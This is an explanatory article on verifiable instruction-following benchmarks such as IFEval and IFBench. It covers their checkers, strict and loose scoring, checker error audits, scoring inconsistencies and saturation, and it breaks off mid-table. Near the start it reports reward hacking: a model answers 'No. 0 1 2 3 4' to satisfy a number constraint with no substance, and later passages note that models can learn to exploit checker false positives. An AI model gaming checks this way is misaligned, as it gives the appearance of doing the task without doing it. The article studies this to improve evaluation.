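# Verifiable instruction-following benchmarks for language models and their use as validation sets

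## What is a verifiable instruction, and why test models with one?

A verifiable instruction is a condition on a language model's answer that a short computer program can check, such as a word limit or a required keyword. Researchers collect these instructions into benchmarks. They send a model a few hundred prompts, run the checking programs on its answers, and report how often the answers meet the conditions. The best known benchmarks are IFEval, from Google in 2023, and IFBench, from 2025. AI companies quote the scores when they release a model, and developers use them during training to choose which version of a model to keep.

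In the prompt "Write a recipe for lentil soup. Use at most 100 words and mention cumin at least twice", the *request* is the task itself, writing the recipe, and the *constraints* are the conditions attached to it, here the word limit and the keyword. A program called a *checker* can test both constraints. It splits the answer at spaces to count the words, then counts the occurrences of "cumin", and it gives the same result every time. It does not test whether the text is a recipe or whether anyone could cook from it, so the answer "Cumin, cumin" would pass.

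Strong models produce similar answers. In one case from *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026), a constraint required exactly five numbers, and DeepSeek V4 Pro answered only "No. 0 1 2 3 4". The checker passed it. Three LLM judges (language models that rate other models' answers) gave it an average of 2.00 on a scale from 1 to 10, though the same model had scored 9.33 on the same request without the constraint. Yoon and colleagues therefore measure *constraint satisfaction* (how far an answer meets the attached constraints) separately from *response quality* (how well it serves the request).

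The term "verifiable instructions" comes from the paper that introduced IFEval, *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023). The paper contrasts them with instructions such as "write with a funny tone", which sets no standard for what counts as funny, so two careful readers can disagree about an answer however closely they read it. "Write 450 to 500 words" is verifiable because it sets a standard to check the answer against. Zhou and colleagues concede that very few instructions are verifiable without any edge cases. For example, a naive checker can give the wrong result if a required closing phrase is in bold.

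A prompt can also include demands that no checker covers. One of IFEval's sample prompts asks who built the first artificial ice rink, with the name, location and year under numbered keys, in fewer than 487 words. Only the word limit counts as a verifiable instruction, so a response could give the wrong builder and city, leave out the keys, and still get full marks if it stayed under the limit.

### How a base model becomes an assistant

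A language model's first round of training, pretraining, does not teach it to respect a word limit. It produces a *base model*, a network that continues text by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) asked LLaMA-13B, a base model, for three examples of how a central bank's bond purchases affect daily life. It gave "increasing the money supply" three times, with small variations. Vicuna-13B, the same network after further training on conversations, explained the effects on interest rates, inflation and employment.

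The further training goes by the name of post-training, and *WildTrace* (2026) lists the three methods that developers typically combine:

- **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains the model to imitate example answers. The prompt serves as context, and only the tokens of the answer count towards the loss.
- **Direct preference optimization (DPO)** uses pairs of a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. It raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measured against a fixed reference model.
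- **Reinforcement learning** lets the model write its own answers and strengthens whatever earns a reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward is a program's verdict, for instance that a sum is right or a constraint met.

The pattern goes back to InstructGPT, the OpenAI model described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Contractors wrote example answers for SFT and then ranked the model's outputs. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict those rankings, and its predictions served as the reward in reinforcement learning. The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which had no such training. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name RLVR and openly documented a recipe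 that applies SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) kept the same order. Amazon's recipe in *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) instead follows SFT with seven more stages, one of them devoted to instruction following, and has no DPO stage.

All of these stages need prompts, and SFT and DPO also need answers, in quantities that few organisations can pay people to write. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes using about 20,000 human-annotated examples, while a synthetic pipeline produced over 98% of the fine-tuning data. NVIDIA said that human data takes too much time and money to collect, and *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) gives cost as the reason for the field's general move to model-written data. Lambert and colleagues add that developers can tailor synthetic data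 to the skill they want to train. However, models left to invent prompts fall into repetitive patterns, so Lambert and colleagues had the generator write from the viewpoint of some 250,000 personas, such as a machine learning researcher who works on neural networks.

Rufus-Air's SFT mix contains 9.01 million examples from 17 public datasets, several of them full of model-written answers, and Amazon commissioned no new human annotation. Nobody reads that many examples, which is probably a good part of the appeal of a check that runs automatically.

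### People, judges and programs

An open-ended answer has no answer key, so somebody or something has to grade it.

Researchers judge other evaluation methods against human ratings, which are slow and expensive to collect. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, screened and onboarded them, wrote detailed guidelines for each task, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The contractors who produced the training data still agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Some of the disagreement came from differences in taste and some from guesswork, since the contractors had not written most of the prompts and had to infer what the user wanted.

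An LLM judge costs far less. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, list prices from $0.15 to $5.00 per million input tokens for the 21 judges they tested, so a judge that reads a thousand tokens per answer can grade a thousand answers for five dollars or less. The evidence for trusting such judges comes largely from Zheng and colleagues, who found that, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts in 85% of comparisons, while the experts agreed with each other in 81%.

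LLM judges make systematic errors. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two deliberately similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. When they padded 23 answers with a reworded copy of a list already in them, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each rated the padded version higher in 21 cases, and GPT-4 did so in two. Judges have improved since, though unevenly. Across roughly 541,000 judgments, Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between an answer's extra length and the verdict, though this is a weaker test than deliberate padding. Position bias ranged from near zero in Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 in Qwen 3 8B, where one of the two positions won about 69% of the time.

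They also object to raw agreement as a yardstick, because two graders who toss coins will agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases in which the two graders agree, and $p_e$ is the share in which they would agree by luck alone. On the MT-Bench comparisons, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the human label 84.9% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.511. Some of that gap may come from ties, which the raw figure leaves out. But even with two options and a chance rate of one half, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of only about 0.70, because raw agreement includes matches that would occur by chance.

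A checker costs practically nothing per answer and isn't biased by the order in which answers appear. But it applies its rules literally, so it fails a sound answer if its programmer did not foresee the formatting, and passes an answer with no substance if it contains the five numbers the instruction asked for. Disagreements between human graders tend to average out when there are enough of them, but a checker makes the same mistake every time. If a model's answers trigger a mistaken pass during training, the model can be rewarded for it repeatedly.

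### Why a falling loss is not enough

Developers divide their examples into three sets. The model learns from the *training set*. Developers keep the *validation set*, also called a development set, out of training and use it to choose between data mixes, settings or *checkpoints* (copies of the model saved at different points in training). They use the *test set* only once, after making all these choices, to estimate how the finished model will perform.

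Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained LIMA on an unusually small set of 1,000 prompts with answers, held back 50 prompts for development and tested the model on 300 others. One group of authors wrote prompts for training and development, and a different group wrote most of the test prompts, though a footnote mentions that the two groups had talked beforehand, so the separation was not complete. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues split the prompts by user, so that nobody's prompts appeared on both sides. Separating development prompts from test prompts matters because the checkpoint that scores best on a finite set of examples does so partly by luck, so its score on those examples overstates its ability.

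Lambert and colleagues apply the division to whole benchmarks. They used one suite to guide the development of Tülu 3 and did not look at its scores on a second suite until the end. IFEval belonged to the development suite, so it served as a validation set in that project, whether or not it was designed for that purpose.

A cheaper signal is available at every step of training, namely the loss. For SFT it is the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_N$ of a reference answer, given the prompt $x$ and the tokens before:

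$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log p(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

On the training set, this number can fall simply because the model has memorised the answers. Using the validation set removes that problem, but a deeper one remains because the formula only scores someone else's answer, one token at a time, given the correct earlier tokens. A word limit applies to the whole answer, so a model can find every token of a 95-word recipe highly probable and still write 130 words when it produces its own.

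Several groups have found that a model can keep improving after its validation loss stops falling. InstructGPT's validation loss stopped improving after one epoch (one pass through the training data), but Ouyang and colleagues found that human ratings kept rising with more epochs, and they trained for 16. In *Instruct-SkillMix* (2024), the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss won 16.5% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark with an LLM judge, while a later checkpoint that the developers chose by the judged quality of its answers won 29.77%. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that act as agents. The loss was lowest after the first epoch in 10 of 11 runs, but the best checkpoint always came from the third epoch or later.

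In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) found that over 75 training runs, mostly in mathematics, the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss did 0.76 percentage points worse than the last checkpoint. Choosing by the accuracy of generated answers beat choosing by loss, but it did not clearly beat keeping the last checkpoint, which needs no validation data. The evidence against loss is therefore stronger than the evidence for any replacement. None of these experiments tested models on verifiable constraints, but the reason for the gap between loss and accuracy still applies, because a constraint, like a maths answer, can be judged right or wrong only in text the model has produced.

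### Three meanings of "alignment"

Researchers who study instruction following often say that they measure or improve "alignment". The word has at least three meanings in their papers: meeting the constraints a user has stated, giving answers that people prefer, and being safe and honest. Ouyang and colleagues cover all three by defining an aligned model as one that acts on the user's explicit intentions, such as instructions, and implicit ones, such as an expectation of truthful and harmless answers. They also noted that these goals can conflict, most obviously when a user asks for something dangerous. Their contractors prioritized helpfulness when producing training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

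A preferred answer may not follow its instructions. For example, the better of two answers may break the word limit if the other is worse in some other way. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) found LLMBar, a benchmark that pairs a preferred answer with a less preferred one, unreliable for testing compliance because "preference does not indicate instruction following". Preference is also distinct from safety. Zheng and colleagues, who wanted to measure alignment with human preference, acknowledge that their work largely neglects safety.

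All three vary independently in the scores that Lambert and colleagues published for models with about 8 billion parameters. IFEval measures how well a model follows stated constraints, AlpacaEval 2 measures preference with an LLM judge in place of people, and the last column averages six safety tests. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Model | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
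| Tülu 3 after SFT | 72.8 | 12.4 | 93.1 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | 81.1 | 33.5 | 87.2 |
| Tülu 3 after RLVR | 82.4 | 34.5 | 85.5 |
| Magpie 8B | 38.8 | 49.0 | 46.4 |

Magpie, an open model from another group, has the highest preference score of the eight models and checkpoints in the comparison and the lowest score on the other two measures. Lambert and colleagues attribute many of the lowest values in their comparison to formatting failures and repetition, which may partly explain Magpie's low scores. This caveat hardly applies to Tülu 3's own safety average, which started high and fell 7.6 points while constraint satisfaction and preference both rose.

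## How does IFEval turn an answer into a score, and how often is the checker wrong?

IFEval has 541 prompts, and each one attaches between one and three constraints to a request. The constraints come from 25 *constraint templates*, general forms with blanks to fill in, such as "at most N words". Zhou and colleagues picked templates that they thought were either easy to check or common in real use, and they sorted them into nine groups:

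| Group | Templates | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 4 | Include certain words; avoid certain words; use a letter N times |
| Language | 1 | Answer only in a given language |
| Length | 4 | At least, around or at most N words; N paragraphs |
| Detectable content | 2 | Add a postscript; leave at least N placeholders such as [address] |
| Detectable format | 6 | Exactly N bullet points; a title in double angular brackets; JSON |
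| Combination | 2 | Repeat the request before answering; give two different responses |
| Letter case | 3 | Only capitals; only lowercase; a set number of words in capitals |
| Start and end | 2 | Finish with an exact phrase; put the answer in quotation marks |
| Punctuation | 1 | No commas |

Each template has its own checker, which tests the answer against a small record of settings stored with the prompt, not against the prompt's wording. For example, a prompt that asks for a blog post of at least 400 words has a record containing the relation "at least" and the number 400. A verdict is reliable only if the wording, the record and the checker all agree, and IFEval has had at least one error in each.

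The quickest way to write such prompts would be to add random constraints to a list of requests. Zhou and colleagues saw two problems with that. Constraints can clash, as when one asks for five paragraphs and another for fewer than 20 words. And if every word limit has the same phrasing, a model may do well because it knows the phrase, not because it can keep to a limit. They therefore worked in four steps:

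1. They appended one to three randomly chosen constraints to each base request.
2. They showed a language model a few examples and had it pick out illogical prompts, which they removed.
3. They had a model rephrase the remaining prompts, again from a few examples, to vary the wording.
4. They checked and edited the rephrased prompts by hand, one at a time.

Clashes are common enough to justify the filter. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, combined 22 constraints at random and deliberately left the clashes in. Of the 231 possible pairs, 15 were logically impossible to satisfy together. For instance, an answer cannot be valid JSON and also contain the section headers that several other constraints required.

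### Strict and loose scores

For an answer $r$ and a constraint $c$, the *strict* score is simply the checker's verdict:

$$s(r,c)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the checker accepts } r \text{ for } c\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Chat models tend to decorate their answers with bold type, a friendly opening or an offer of more help, and any of these can break a constraint that the answer otherwise meets. IFEval's *loose* score makes allowance for this by running the checker on cleaned versions of the answer as well. There are three clean-up operations:

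- remove the asterisks that mark bold and italic text in markdown, the plain-text formatting that chat models use
- remove the first line, which may only say "Sure, here it is:"
- remove the last line, which may only say "Hope it helps."

Each operation can be on or off, which gives $2^3 = 8$ versions $T_1(r), \dots, T_8(r)$, one of them the unchanged answer. The constraint counts as met if any version passes:

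$$\ell(r,c)=\max_{t=1,\dots,8} s(T_t(r),c)$$

The loose score can never be lower than the strict one, because the unchanged answer is among the eight versions checked. The maximum is taken separately for each constraint, so an answer can pass one constraint with its first line in place and another with that line removed, even if no single version meets both.

IFEval then adds up the verdicts in two ways. *Prompt-level accuracy* is the share of prompts with every constraint met, and *instruction-level accuracy* is the share of single constraints met. For $n$ prompts, where prompt $i$ has $m_i$ constraints and $s_{ij}$ is the verdict on the $j$-th of them:

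$$\text{prompt-level}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\prod_{j=1}^{m_i}s_{ij}\qquad\qquad \text{instruction-level}=\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}s_{ij}}{\sum_{i}m_i}$$

Replacing $s$ with $\ell$ gives the loose versions, so there are four metrics. The four invented answers below show how much the metrics can differ.

| Request and constraints | Answer | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe: at most 100 words; "cumin" at least twice | 95 words, with "cumin" three times | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
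| Email: end with "P.S. I do like the cake" | Ends with the phrase, but "I do like the cake" is in bold | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Poem: no commas; a title in double angular brackets | Opens with the line "Sure, here it is:", then gives a titled poem without commas | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Packing list: at most 40 words; all lowercase; include "passport" | 46 lowercase words, ten of them in the last line, and no "passport" | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

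Under strict checking, the answers meet four of the eight constraints, so the instruction-level score is 50%. Only the recipe meets all of its constraints, so the prompt-level score is one in four, or 25%. Under loose checking, the answers meet seven of the eight constraints and three of the four prompts pass, which raises the scores to 87.5% and 75%.

Loose scoring correctly passes the email and the poem, which are sound answers with decoration around them. It also passes the packing list, which is six words too long and meets the word limit only because some of the eight versions lack the last line. This is a *false positive*, or undeserved pass, as opposed to a *false negative*, or undeserved failure. Zhou and colleagues introduced the loose score to reduce false negatives, acknowledged that it would produce false positives of this kind, and recommended it as a complement to the strict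 score.

Prompt-level accuracy drops quickly as the number of constraints grows. If a model meets each constraint 90% of the time and the outcomes are independent, it meets all three constraints of a prompt with probability $0.9^3$, or about 73%. Real constraints are not independent, though. When Anand and Chattaraj tested pairs of constraints on Claude Sonnet 4.6, 26 of the 216 satisfiable pairs failed together significantly more often than their separate rates predicted, and 42 did significantly better than predicted. In one extreme case, the model always met the constraints "exactly five bullets" and a section of at least two assumptions when they were tested separately, but never met both together. It probably wrote the assumptions as bullets too, which would have made the bullet count wrong.

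The first IFEval scores date from late 2023 and cover two models, GPT-4 and PaLM 2 S, a small Google model:

| Model | Prompt, strict | Instruction, strict | Prompt, loose | Instruction, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76.9 | 83.6 | 79.3 | 85.4 |
| PaLM 2 S | 43.1 | 55.8 | 47.0 | 59.1 |

Zhou and colleagues warned against using these scores to rank the models, which differ greatly in size. The scores are also now out of date. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 95.9% on the strict prompt-level metric, so it failed only about 22 of the 541 prompts. With so few failures left, it matters a good deal whether the model or the benchmark caused them.

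### Flaws in the checkers and the prompts

The bold postscript in the table is Zhou and colleagues' example of a checker error, where the asterisks break an exact string match. Their checkers allow for some common variations like this, and the loose score accepts more of them.

Other errors are unrelated to formatting. One IFEval prompt asks for a tweet with at least four hashtags. The benchmark treats this as a letter-frequency constraint with "#" as the letter, but the original program handles only the letters a to z, so it cannot count hashtags.

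Another prompt requires the letter "o" to appear at least six times, but its stored record has "less than 6", so the checker fails answers that follow the instruction and may well pass answers that ignore it.

Some prompts are impossible to satisfy. One asks for a story plot without commas, but also tells the model to first repeat the request word for word, and the request contains a comma. No answer can meet both constraints under strict scoring. Under loose scoring, an answer can pass by accident if it repeats the request on a single line and then gives the plot without commas. The checker marks the repetition constraint as met because the unchanged answer satisfies it, and the comma constraint as met because the answer without its first line satisfies it.

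Dong and colleagues corrected flaws like these before building IFEval++, an extension of IFEval that adds nine variants of each prompt. They found the flaws by manual review and from community reports. Their list of revised prompts breaks down as follows:

| Problem | Correction | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The checker for all-capital or all-lowercase text assumes English, but the prompt does not mention it | Add "in English" | 29 |
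| The constraints contradict each other, as in the comma case | Remove one of them | 6 |
| The prompt contradicts the stored record, as with the letter "o" | Rewrite the prompt to match the record | 5 |
| The checker requires two distinct responses, but the prompt only asks for two | Ask for two different ones | 4 |
| The prompt bans all other languages but requires words from one | Allow a few foreign words | 3 |
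| The checker requires an exact number of sections, but the prompt gives a minimum | Replace "at least" with "exactly" | 1 |
| The prompt asks for six asterisks but shows seven | Correct the typo | 1 |

That makes 49 prompts, or 9.1% of the benchmark. This count excludes the repair of the "#" counter, because that repair changed the program, not the prompt. Most of the corrections changed the user's request to fit what the program can check.

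The 9.1% overstates the problem, because 29 of those prompts only needed the words "in English" added. Models nearly always answer an English prompt in English, so the omission probably changed few verdicts. The other 20 prompts make up 3.7% of the benchmark. The worst are the 11 with contradictory constraints or a contradictory record, which a model cannot pass by following the instructions. This limits a model that follows every instruction to 530 of the 541 uncorrected prompts, or 98.0%, on the strict prompt-level metric.

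### How often checkers err

An audit can measure a checker's error rate by having someone judge whether a sample of answers met each constraint, without seeing the checker's verdicts, and then comparing the two sets of judgments. A list of known flaws can't provide that rate, because it depends on how hard people have looked. Three audits from 2026 used roughly this method on checkers that resemble IFEval's. None covered IFEval's own code, so they indicate what to expect from such checkers but don't directly measure the benchmark's error rate.

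Anand and Chattaraj report the most favourable result. They compared 19 of their checkers with about 500 human labels, and 18 agreed with the labels every time. The other, which checks for "at least two named sources", wrongly rejected three of 15 answers.

This near-perfect agreement is based on only 15 to 31 labels per checker. A checker that agrees 15 times out of 15 could still have a true error rate of up to 18% at 95% confidence, and 31 out of 31 lowers that limit only to about 9%. Three other checkers received only a spot check. The audited checkers had also already been repaired. A pilot audit had led Anand and Chattaraj to accept cosmetic differences, such as any style of list marker, which reversed 8.0% of all verdicts. The main audit then exposed a bug in the checker for short titles, which mistook the line that opens a code block for a title. Anand and Chattaraj fixed the bug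 and rescored the answers before calculating the agreement. Their figure therefore describes checkers after debugging, and the 8.0% may be a better guide to checkers that nobody has audited.

In *CAPITU* (2026), a benchmark in Brazilian Portuguese, one human annotator audited 100 of the checkers' verdicts and disagreed with eight. All eight were false negatives, meaning correct answers that the checkers had failed. The checkers had failed 47 answers in total, so about one failure in six was wrong. The errors were concentrated in three checking functions, and the suggested fixes concern contractions, bullet lists and an overly short list of connective words. *CAPITU* estimates that the errors change most models' strict accuracy by one to two percentage points, and concludes that its published scores are lower bounds. That conclusion is plausible but a little too strong, because a false-positive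 rate of about 5% could still produce no errors among the 53 passes.

*Logical AI OS* (2026) found the checker much less reliable on constraints on structure. Its audit covered 214 verdicts on answers from three models, some of them in Chinese. These verdicts included 94 failures on constraints that require a program to first work out the answer's structure, such as the number of items or the presence of a title. Only 30 of the 94 were right. Another 49 were measurement errors, and in the other 15 the checker's interpretation did not match the meaning of the prompt. For example, the program did not recognise numbered lists as lists, and it treated the traditional and simplified forms of a Chinese word as different words. Checks of length and forbidden characters were largely reliable, and a sample of 60 passes contained no measurement errors. The auditors were two language models that agreed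 with each other on 87.4% of the verdicts, so the exact counts are less trustworthy than human labels would be.

IFEval also has structural constraints on bullets, sections, titles and paragraphs, but its prompts usually specify the markup, for instance that bullet points begin with an asterisk or that three asterisks separate paragraphs. A checker that accepts only one format is less likely to be wrong when the prompt has asked for that format. IFEval's error rate on structure is therefore probably well below that in *Logical AI OS*, though higher than its error rate on word counts.

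In all three audits, most or all of the errors were undeserved failures. Checkers for mathematical answers also tend to err by rejecting correct answers. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in the programs that supply rewards for reinforcement learning. On mathematics, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers accepted only 86% to 93% of all correct answers. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct and had been rejected mostly because of differences in language, formatting or notation.

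Gupta and Joshi found that tests for computer code err in the other direction, accepting faulty programs. They conclude that the direction of error depends on what a checker tests and who built it. An audit of ordinary answers can also miss false positives that such answers rarely trigger but that a model might learn to exploit during training.

Programmers look for such cases by *fuzzing*, which means feeding a program many deliberately awkward inputs. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) planted bugs in checkers for mathematical answers, JSON tool calls (structured commands that a model sends to other software) and short programs, then fuzzed the checkers. One buggy mathematics checker, for instance, accepted the first number anywhere in the answer. The buggy checkers accepted 83% of the wrong mathematical answers, 87% of the wrong tool calls and 56% of the wrong programs, while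 stricter versions accepted none of these.

These rates don't measure how often checkers fail in practice, because Ray planted the bugs and wrote the inputs to trigger them. The study also did not test IFEval's checkers. It does show how much damage a small, realistic mistake can do, and it offers an easy way to find one, by running a lenient and a strict checker on the same answers and inspecting every case where they differ.

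Ray also tested existing software without planted bugs. The widely available tool math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. All ten contained the right value but did not state it in the required final form, so the result could reflect a difference in standards as easily as a bug. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60, but it could parse only 76 of the 100 test cases, while math-verify could parse 90. IFEval's strict and loose scores involve the same trade-off, because every allowance for a harmless variation also lets in some answers that should fail.

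### Why one model can have several scores

Two reports of "IFEval accuracy" may not be comparable even if the checkers are perfect, most commonly because they use different metrics. GPT-4's first results range from 76.9 to 85.4 depending on the metric, and PaLM 2 S's from 43.1 to 59.1. Dong and colleagues use the strict prompt-level metric, which they say the developers of DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2 also use. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) instead averages all four metrics, which would give GPT-4 a score of 81.3. Comparing that average with another model's strict prompt-level score would credit GPT-4 with 4.4 extra points solely because the metrics differ.

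Reasoning models create a problem that did not exist when IFEval appeared, because they write out their thinking, often at length, before the final answer. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) describes a default setup in a public evaluation framework that runs the checkers on everything the model writes, including the thinking. A comma in the reasoning then breaks a ban on commas, and the reasoning counts toward the word limit. The loose score does not fix this, because dropping the first or last line does not remove the reasoning. The error can also raise a model's score, since long reasoning could make a short answer pass a requirement of "at least 400 words".

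To avoid the problem, *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* removed the thinking and checked only the final answers. Models trained with two competing methods then scored 77.6 and 78.2. These scores can be compared with each other, but not with the score previously published for one of the methods, because that check included the thinking.

The chat template, a set of markers showing where the user's message ends and the model's answer should begin, can also affect the score. Developers train assistants with one, but an evaluator can leave it out and send the prompt as plain text. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* applies each model's stored template for IFEval but not for its other static benchmarks, so the prompt format can change within a single table of results.

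Whether to use the chat template can matter a lot. In a direct comparison, *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) found that the template lowered accuracy in all six models tested, usually by a substantial amount. However, that comparison used 200 mathematics questions for each model. IFEval's prompts are much closer to the conversations that chat templates are made for, so the template could easily raise accuracy there.

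Evaluators also set a maximum output length, which was 1,280 tokens in the DPO study. If a model reaches the limit, its answer is cut off before any required closing phrase or the final bracket of a JSON object. A reasoning model might reach the limit before it starts to answer.

The system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's message, has a smaller and less predictable effect. Dong and colleagues tested six system prompts on IFEval++ and measured how often a model passed all ten versions of a prompt. The developers' default tended to work best. Some system prompts that gave the model a persona lowered the pass rate by up to 8.2%, and one that urged the model to follow instructions did not raise it.

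Finally, a single run doesn't show how much a model's answers vary. Dong and colleagues normally used *greedy decoding*, in which the model always picks the most probable next token and so gives a reproducible answer. They then sampled ten random answers to each original IFEval prompt. Llama 3.3 70B scored 92.1% with greedy decoding, but all ten of its random answers passed on only 85.6% of the prompts. For the smaller Qwen2.5 7B, the figures were 73.0% and 53.0%, so on at least a fifth of the prompts it passed with greedy decoding but failed with at least one of the ten random answers.

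## Do high scores carry over to new constraints, wordings and conversations?

The best models now fail so few IFEval prompts that their scores hardly distinguish them. Dong and colleagues measured GPT-5 at 95.9%, and much smaller models are close behind. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) noted that many leading models scored above 80%, some with only 2 billion parameters. LLM Reference, a site that collects published scores, lists 96.66% for LFM3-1.7B, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, based on developer Liquid AI's model card as of November 2026. For an earlier model, Liquid AI reported the average of IFEval's four metrics. If it did so again, the strict prompt-level score is probably a few points lower, but still close to GPT-5's.

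### What saturation means

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark *saturated* when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are also near the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. If the scores are close together but well below that limit, it calls this *stagnation*, since better models may still score higher.

They measure the closeness with an index. For a benchmark with $n$ test items, let $s_1$ be the best model's score and $s_5$ the fifth best. Then

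$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1)}{n_{\text{eff}}} + \dfrac{s_5(1-s_5)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}}, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \sqrt{n}$$

$R$ compares the gap between the two models with the gap that chance alone could produce. An index near 1 means that the top five models are indistinguishable, and Akhtar and colleagues consider an index of at least 0.7 high. Their sample of 60 benchmarks includes IFEval, and 29 of the 60 reached that level.

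If the best model scores 96.7% on IFEval's 541 prompts and the fifth best scores 95%, the index is 0.92, or very high. But this depends heavily on the square root in $n_{\text{eff}}$, which treats 541 prompts as if they were only 23. With all 541, the index drops to 0.14, or low. Akhtar and colleagues introduced the square root to keep a few huge benchmarks from dominating their comparison. When they removed it, the benchmarks kept roughly the same order, but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same category out of five. An ordinary significance test is less ambiguous here, because a gap of 1.7 points is about 1.4 standard errors even with the full 541 prompts and could easily be chance. The scores are also close to 98.0%, the highest possible on the uncorrected benchmark, so IFEval meets both conditions at the top of the table.

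The study found that saturation was most strongly linked to a benchmark's age and the size of its test set. The link with size is partly built into the formula, because a larger $n$ lowers the index for the same gap. Keeping the test set private made no visible difference, though only four of the 60 benchmarks had private test sets.

Akhtar and colleagues don't regard saturation as bad in itself, since it may mean that models have mastered the skill being tested. For IFEval, that skill could be following precise instructions in general, or only following the 25 kinds of instruction in the benchmark, which have been public since 2023.

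### IFEval-OOD and IFBench

Lambert and colleagues ran an early test of this for Tülu 3 using IFEval-OOD ("out of distribution"), a benchmark they built to resemble IFEval but with different constraints. It was one of the benchmarks they did not look at until the end of the project. The models they compared scored between 19% and 35% on it.

Pyatkin and colleagues, most of them from the same institute, Ai2, released IFBench in 2025. They collected constraints that language model users outside their team had tried, and wrote others to cover basic skills such as counting and copying. They kept only those that a short Python program could check, which left 58 new templates. One requires two statements for every question in the text, and another requires a story of 26 sentences that begin with the letters A to Z in order.

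The requests come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. Pyatkin and colleagues used only prompts left out of the published collection, so that models were unlikely to have trained on them. Human annotators then checked that each constraint suited its request, since a rule about code makes no sense for a summary. The benchmark has 300 prompts with one or two constraints each and computes strict and loose scores much as IFEval does.

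IFBench has a single-turn and a multi-turn form. In the single-turn form, the prompt contains both the request and the constraints. In the multi-turn form, the prompt contains a request, an answer to it, and a second user message asking the model to rewrite that answer to meet a constraint, as when someone asks for a shorter version of a text.

In 2025, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3-32B all scored below 50%. The reasoning model o3 scored higher than all four. Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter model scored 28.9%, compared with 82.4% on IFEval.

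Small models still show the same gap in 2026. The following scores come from two comparisons by Liquid AI, one in *LFM2.5-VL-3B for Better and Faster Vision Capabilities for the Edge* and the other on the company's model page at Ollama, a site that distributes open models. Multi-IF is a multi-turn, multilingual version of IFEval.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench | Multi-IF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 87.9 | 39.2 | 77.4 |
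| LFM2.5-1.2B-Instruct | 86.2 | 47.3 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 86.2 | 33.5 | 66.7 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 83.0 | 34.1 | 69.4 |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | 82.3 | 25.8 | 59.4 |
| Granite 4.0-1B | 79.6 | 21.0 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 73.7 | 21.3 | 56.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52.4 | 15.9 | 30.2 |

IFEval scores are a poor predictor of IFBench scores in this group. Granite 4.0-1B beats Llama 3.2 1B by 27 points on IFEval but by only five on IFBench. Liquid AI's two models are four points apart on IFEval and more than 21 apart on IFBench, where the smaller one leads. The two comparisons may have used different settings, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

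### How far IFBench scores have risen

Large models have improved a great deal. In late November 2026, Grok 4.3 led Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* leaderboard with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 at 82.9%. The company runs the tests itself.

Most of that progress had happened by the spring. In May, Ai2 (2026) reported Artificial Analysis' scores for the leading model families:

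| Models | IFBench, May 2026 |
|---|---|
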